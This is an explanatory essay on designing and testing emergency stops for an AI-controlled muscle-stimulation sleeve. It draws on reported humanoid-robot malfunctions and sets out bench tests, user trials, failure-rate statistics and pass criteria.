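Marking a stop button clearly also makes it easier for pranksters to find. Washington's transit authority once kept its escalator buttons inconspicuous because a prankster's sudden stop could throw riders off balance. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. An EMS sleeve that stops unexpectedly rarely hurts anyone, so its button should be large and clearly labelled. The maker should also test whether a stranger can find it.

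### Robots that struck, gripped or thrashed

The best-known dispute about emergency stops on humanoid robots is a lawsuit against the Californian company Figure AI. Its former head of product safety, Robert Gruendel, sued in federal court on 21 November 2025 (Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks*, 2025). According to *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, the complaint alleges that Figure dropped the certification of its emergency stop, and that it removed another safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked. Employees allegedly stood near the robots without barriers, training or reliable emergency-stop controls. One malfunctioning robot allegedly punched a steel refrigerator, leaving a gash about 6 millimetres deep and narrowly missing an employee.

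Gruendel says the company fired him for raising such concerns. A Figure spokesperson told CNBC that it fired him for poor performance and called the allegations "falsehoods". Gruendel publicly praised Figure's approach to safety in June 2025, while he still worked there, but his post was mainly about the battery. The allegations are one side's account, not a court's findings. Some of them should be easy to check, because certification produces records.

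Reports on a video that spread in May 2025 show how hard it can be to learn what effect a stop had. In the video, a robot resembling Unitree's H1 humanoid flails its arms while two workers dodge. TechSpot reports that one worker grabbed the harness holding the robot and that the cause of the flailing was unclear. heise online's *Malfunction* says the engineers switched the robot off before it could hurt anyone. According to an AI-written summary in OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025), the robot knocked over the computer controlling it, and only a complete power shutdown ended the incident.

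If that last account is right, a stop command sent from the computer might have failed when the engineers needed it. The three accounts differ too much to establish this, but a tester can easily reproduce the situation by knocking the phone off the table while the sleeve is running.

Another H1 thrashed in July 2025, and this time the operator explained that the team had run software meant for a standing robot while its feet were off the ground (VnExpress' *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*). Control software can cause wild movements when a device is in a position its designers did not expect, so the sleeve's trials should include wearing it on the wrong arm.

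In December 2025, a Unitree G1 kicked an engineer during a motion test (OECD, *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test*, 2025). A kick is over too quickly for anyone to stop it, so only distance or limits on the robot's speed and force would have helped. In August 2026, several humanoids lost control before two robotics events in Beijing, hitting barriers and thrashing about (OECD, *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events*, 2026). One hit a wall, fell on its back and gave off a shower of sparks (Landymore, *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen*, 2026). A crash can evidently leave the battery live, so a stop also has to work on a damaged device.

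*Terrifying Rescue Robot Comes With Instructions To ‘Kill It’* (2026) describes a four-legged robot from the Californian company Satyress that can carry chainsaws. The company says that brakes and locking pins immobilise the robot if a system fails, and that anyone can also stop it by piercing its air reservoirs. Publishing instructions for stopping a machine is a good idea, but this method is a poor one because it could mean approaching a running chainsaw. The company's description is also not a substitute for test results.

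A chess-playing robot failed to release a child's finger at a tournament in Moscow in July 2022. It took one of the seven-year-old boy's pieces, then grabbed his finger as he made his own move, and broke it (AP's *Chess-playing robot breaks child’s finger at Moscow event*, 2022). Adults rushed to help but took about 15 seconds to free his finger (The Washington Times, 2022). If the gripper stayed closed without power, switching off the robot would not have freed him. The gripper should have opened under a light pull.

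Officials said the seven-year-old whose finger the chess robot trapped had moved too soon and had probably broken the safety rules. One called it the first such incident in 15 years (The Moscow Times, 2022). But a child moving too early is predictable, and the robot should have been designed to handle it safely. If no finger had been trapped before, 15 years of uneventful games could not show that a trapped finger would come free.

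### A test plan for a muscle-stimulation sleeve

The EMS sleeve that teaches piano, for example, is worn on the right forearm and has two pairs of pads. A latching stop button on the wearer's chest opens both leads of each pair. It also breaks a loop that holds two relays closed. The relays are wired in series and cut the battery supply when they open. Pulling the plug in the cable disconnects all the pads at once.

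The first tests need no wearer. The tester connects each pair of leads to a 500-ohm resistor in place of the arm and records the current with an oscilloscope. A motorised plunger presses the button, and a sensor marks the moment the button starts to move. At 40 pulses a second, one pulse starts every 25 milliseconds, so the current is zero most of the time even when the sleeve is running. The stop time should therefore be measured from the button's first movement to the last pulse above a set level, say 0.5 milliamps. Recording should continue for a minute afterwards in case the controller restarts and switches the current back on.

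| Fault | How the tester creates it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Crashed software | Halts the processor with the output on | A stop that waits for the processor |
| Hostile software | Loads firmware that holds the output at maximum and ignores the button | A relay that firmware can keep closed |
| No network | Switches off the router and Bluetooth during a movement | A stop that has to go through the phone |
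| Frozen model | Uses a dummy server that sends "close the fingers" and then nothing | A stop that waits for the model to finish |
| Low battery | Feeds the sleeve just enough voltage to run | Electronics that behave unpredictably |
| Charger connected | Plugs it in during a session | A second power source that the stop misses |
| Welded relay | Bridges one relay's contacts with wire, then the other's | A second relay that cannot cut the power alone |
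| Locked account | Cancels the subscription and changes the password during a session | A stop that checks a server |

Faults can also combine. Three software states (running, crashed and hostile), three connection states (working, cut and frozen model), two account states, three power states (full battery, low battery and charger connected) and three relay states (both sound, first bridged and second bridged) make

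3 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 162 combinations

Two presses for each makes 324 presses. At a minute and a half per press, an automatic rig can finish in about eight hours. The list leaves out an empty battery because it delivers no current and so needs only a removal test.

The sleeve cuts the current in two places, so testing both together can miss a fault in one of them. If the button opens the lead contacts, the current through the resistors stops even when both relays have failed. The tester should bridge the lead contacts during the 324 presses so that only the relays can stop the current. The tester should then bridge the relays and test the lead contacts in a shorter run, with the hostile firmware at full output.

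The rig also needs checking. The tester should confirm that current is flowing before each press, since otherwise a "pass" may only mean that the fault had already switched the sleeve off. The tester should also disconnect the button and confirm that the rig records a missed stop. A few runs with a much higher resistance can imitate a dry or half-peeled pad, which may make the stimulator raise its voltage and leave more charge to drain away.

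### Trials with people

The bench tests measure the circuit, but the wearer also has to notice the problem, decide to stop, find the button and press it. A reasonable first trial of this would include thirty people similar to the expected buyers, some with weak hands. They agree beforehand that the sleeve will sometimes move them unintentionally, at a strength each has accepted. A researcher holds a second stop button in case something goes wrong, and any use of it counts as a missed stop.

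- **Startled:** The sleeve suddenly closes the hand in the middle of a piece, just as a door slams. Participants know that something will happen during the session but not when.
- **Tired:** The same thing happens at the end of a 45-minute evening lesson. Fatigue matters, as the home robot study showed.
- **One-handed:** A sling keeps the left arm out of use. The clenched right hand may be unable to press anything, so participants will probably fail unless the maker has added a knee or foot switch.
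- **Bystander:** Someone who has never seen the sleeve comes into the room, and the researcher says only that the wearer needs help.

Each trial measures three intervals: from the unwanted movement to the button press, from the press to the last pulse, and from the last pulse until the pads are off. A maker may want to advertise only the second, which is by far the shortest. If a startled wearer takes two seconds to press the button, reducing the electrical delay from 50 to 20 milliseconds makes no practical difference, but moving the button might shorten those two seconds.

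Removal needs its own trials with the battery flat, the account locked and the charger connected. The ReWalk exoskeleton was recalled over battery packs that caught fire while charging, which is a good reason to include the charger. The Cellmate would have failed a removal trial with its server switched off. Participants should take the sleeve off with one hand, without instructions, while it is damp with sweat.

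### How much the trials prove

Suppose each press fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect result, at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

| Presses without a failure | Failure rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
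| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 143,000 | 0.0021% |

A stop control that works 300 times in a row could still have a failure rate of 1%. If 10,000 people each press stop once a week, that rate means 100 missed stops every week. After 3,000 straight successes, the remaining uncertainty could still mean ten missed stops a week. A sleeve that fails once in 1,000 presses would pass a 300-press test without a failure 74% of the time.

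The last row corresponds to the earlier two-channel example, with about 2.1 missed stops per 100,000 presses. Confirming that rate by trials alone would take the rig about five months and wear out buttons.

The 324 bench presses include only two for each combination of faults, so they can't simply count as 324 trials of normal use. Two successes are statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to 78%. The presses are still informative, because crashed software that can block the stop will usually block it every time, and one press is enough to reveal that. Two presses can easily miss intermittent faults, such as a loose connector.

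User trials have a similar problem. If 30 people press the button ten times each, the 300 presses are not independent, because someone who cannot reach the button will fail all ten. Even if all 30 people succeed, up to about 10% of buyers could still be unable to use it. Showing that the figure is below 1% would take 300 people without a failure.

Circuit analysis has to supply the rest of the evidence. An engineer goes through every part in the stop path and works out what happens if it sticks open, sticks closed, shorts or comes loose. For a sleeve, the engineer should also consider sweat, which is salty and can conduct current across open contacts. The engineer then looks for causes that could disable both cuts at once, and combines the manufacturers' failure figures into an estimate for the whole circuit.

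The analysis also has a weakness, because it assumes the sleeve matches the diagram. A drop of solder between two terminals would not appear in the diagram, but the first press in a bench test would probably expose it, so the maker needs both the analysis and the test.

### Pass criteria

The maker should fix the limits before the first trial. With the illustrative limits used earlier for the sleeve, a tenth of a second for the current and five seconds for removal, the sleeve passes if it meets all of these conditions:

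1. In every bench press, the last pulse above 0.5 milliamps comes within 0.1 seconds, and the current stays off until someone resets the button and deliberately restarts the sleeve.
2. With either relay bridged, the stop still works, and the sleeve refuses to start the next session.
3. Every participant can stop the sleeve alone and take it off with one hand within five seconds of the last pulse. If some people can't, the maker adds another control or states clearly who needs a helper.
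4. Most strangers find and press the button within ten seconds of entering the room.
5. The circuit analysis finds no software in the stop path and no single fault that blocks the stop. The estimated chance of a missed stop is below 1 in 10,000 presses.
6. False stops occur no more than once in ten hours of ordinary wear.

The sleeve fails the bench test if it misses a single stop. The maker then has to find the cause, fix it and restart the count, because the earlier successes came from a different design. A fumbled press also counts as a failure, since blaming the participant would repeat the chess officials' mistake.

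### Retesting after updates

Every update needs a retest, but not always the full programme. After a change to the sleeve's software or the language model, the maker repeats the bench run overnight. New software may use stronger or faster pulses, so the charge could take longer to drain. If a software update ever prevents the stop from working, the exit was never unconditional, and the circuit needs to change.

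A model on someone else's server can change without any action by the sleeve's maker. The maker should use a fixed version where the provider offers one, and otherwise treat any announced change as an update. A new model may also move the hand in new ways, so a few startled-user trials are worth repeating.

A hardware change, such as a cheaper relay, a longer cable or a different button, requires a new circuit analysis as well as the bench run. If the button moves or feels different, the user trials must be repeated too. Someone outside the product team should have to approve the removal of any safety part. According to DDG, a law firm, the complaint against Figure alleges that the company removed one without its safety staff's approval.
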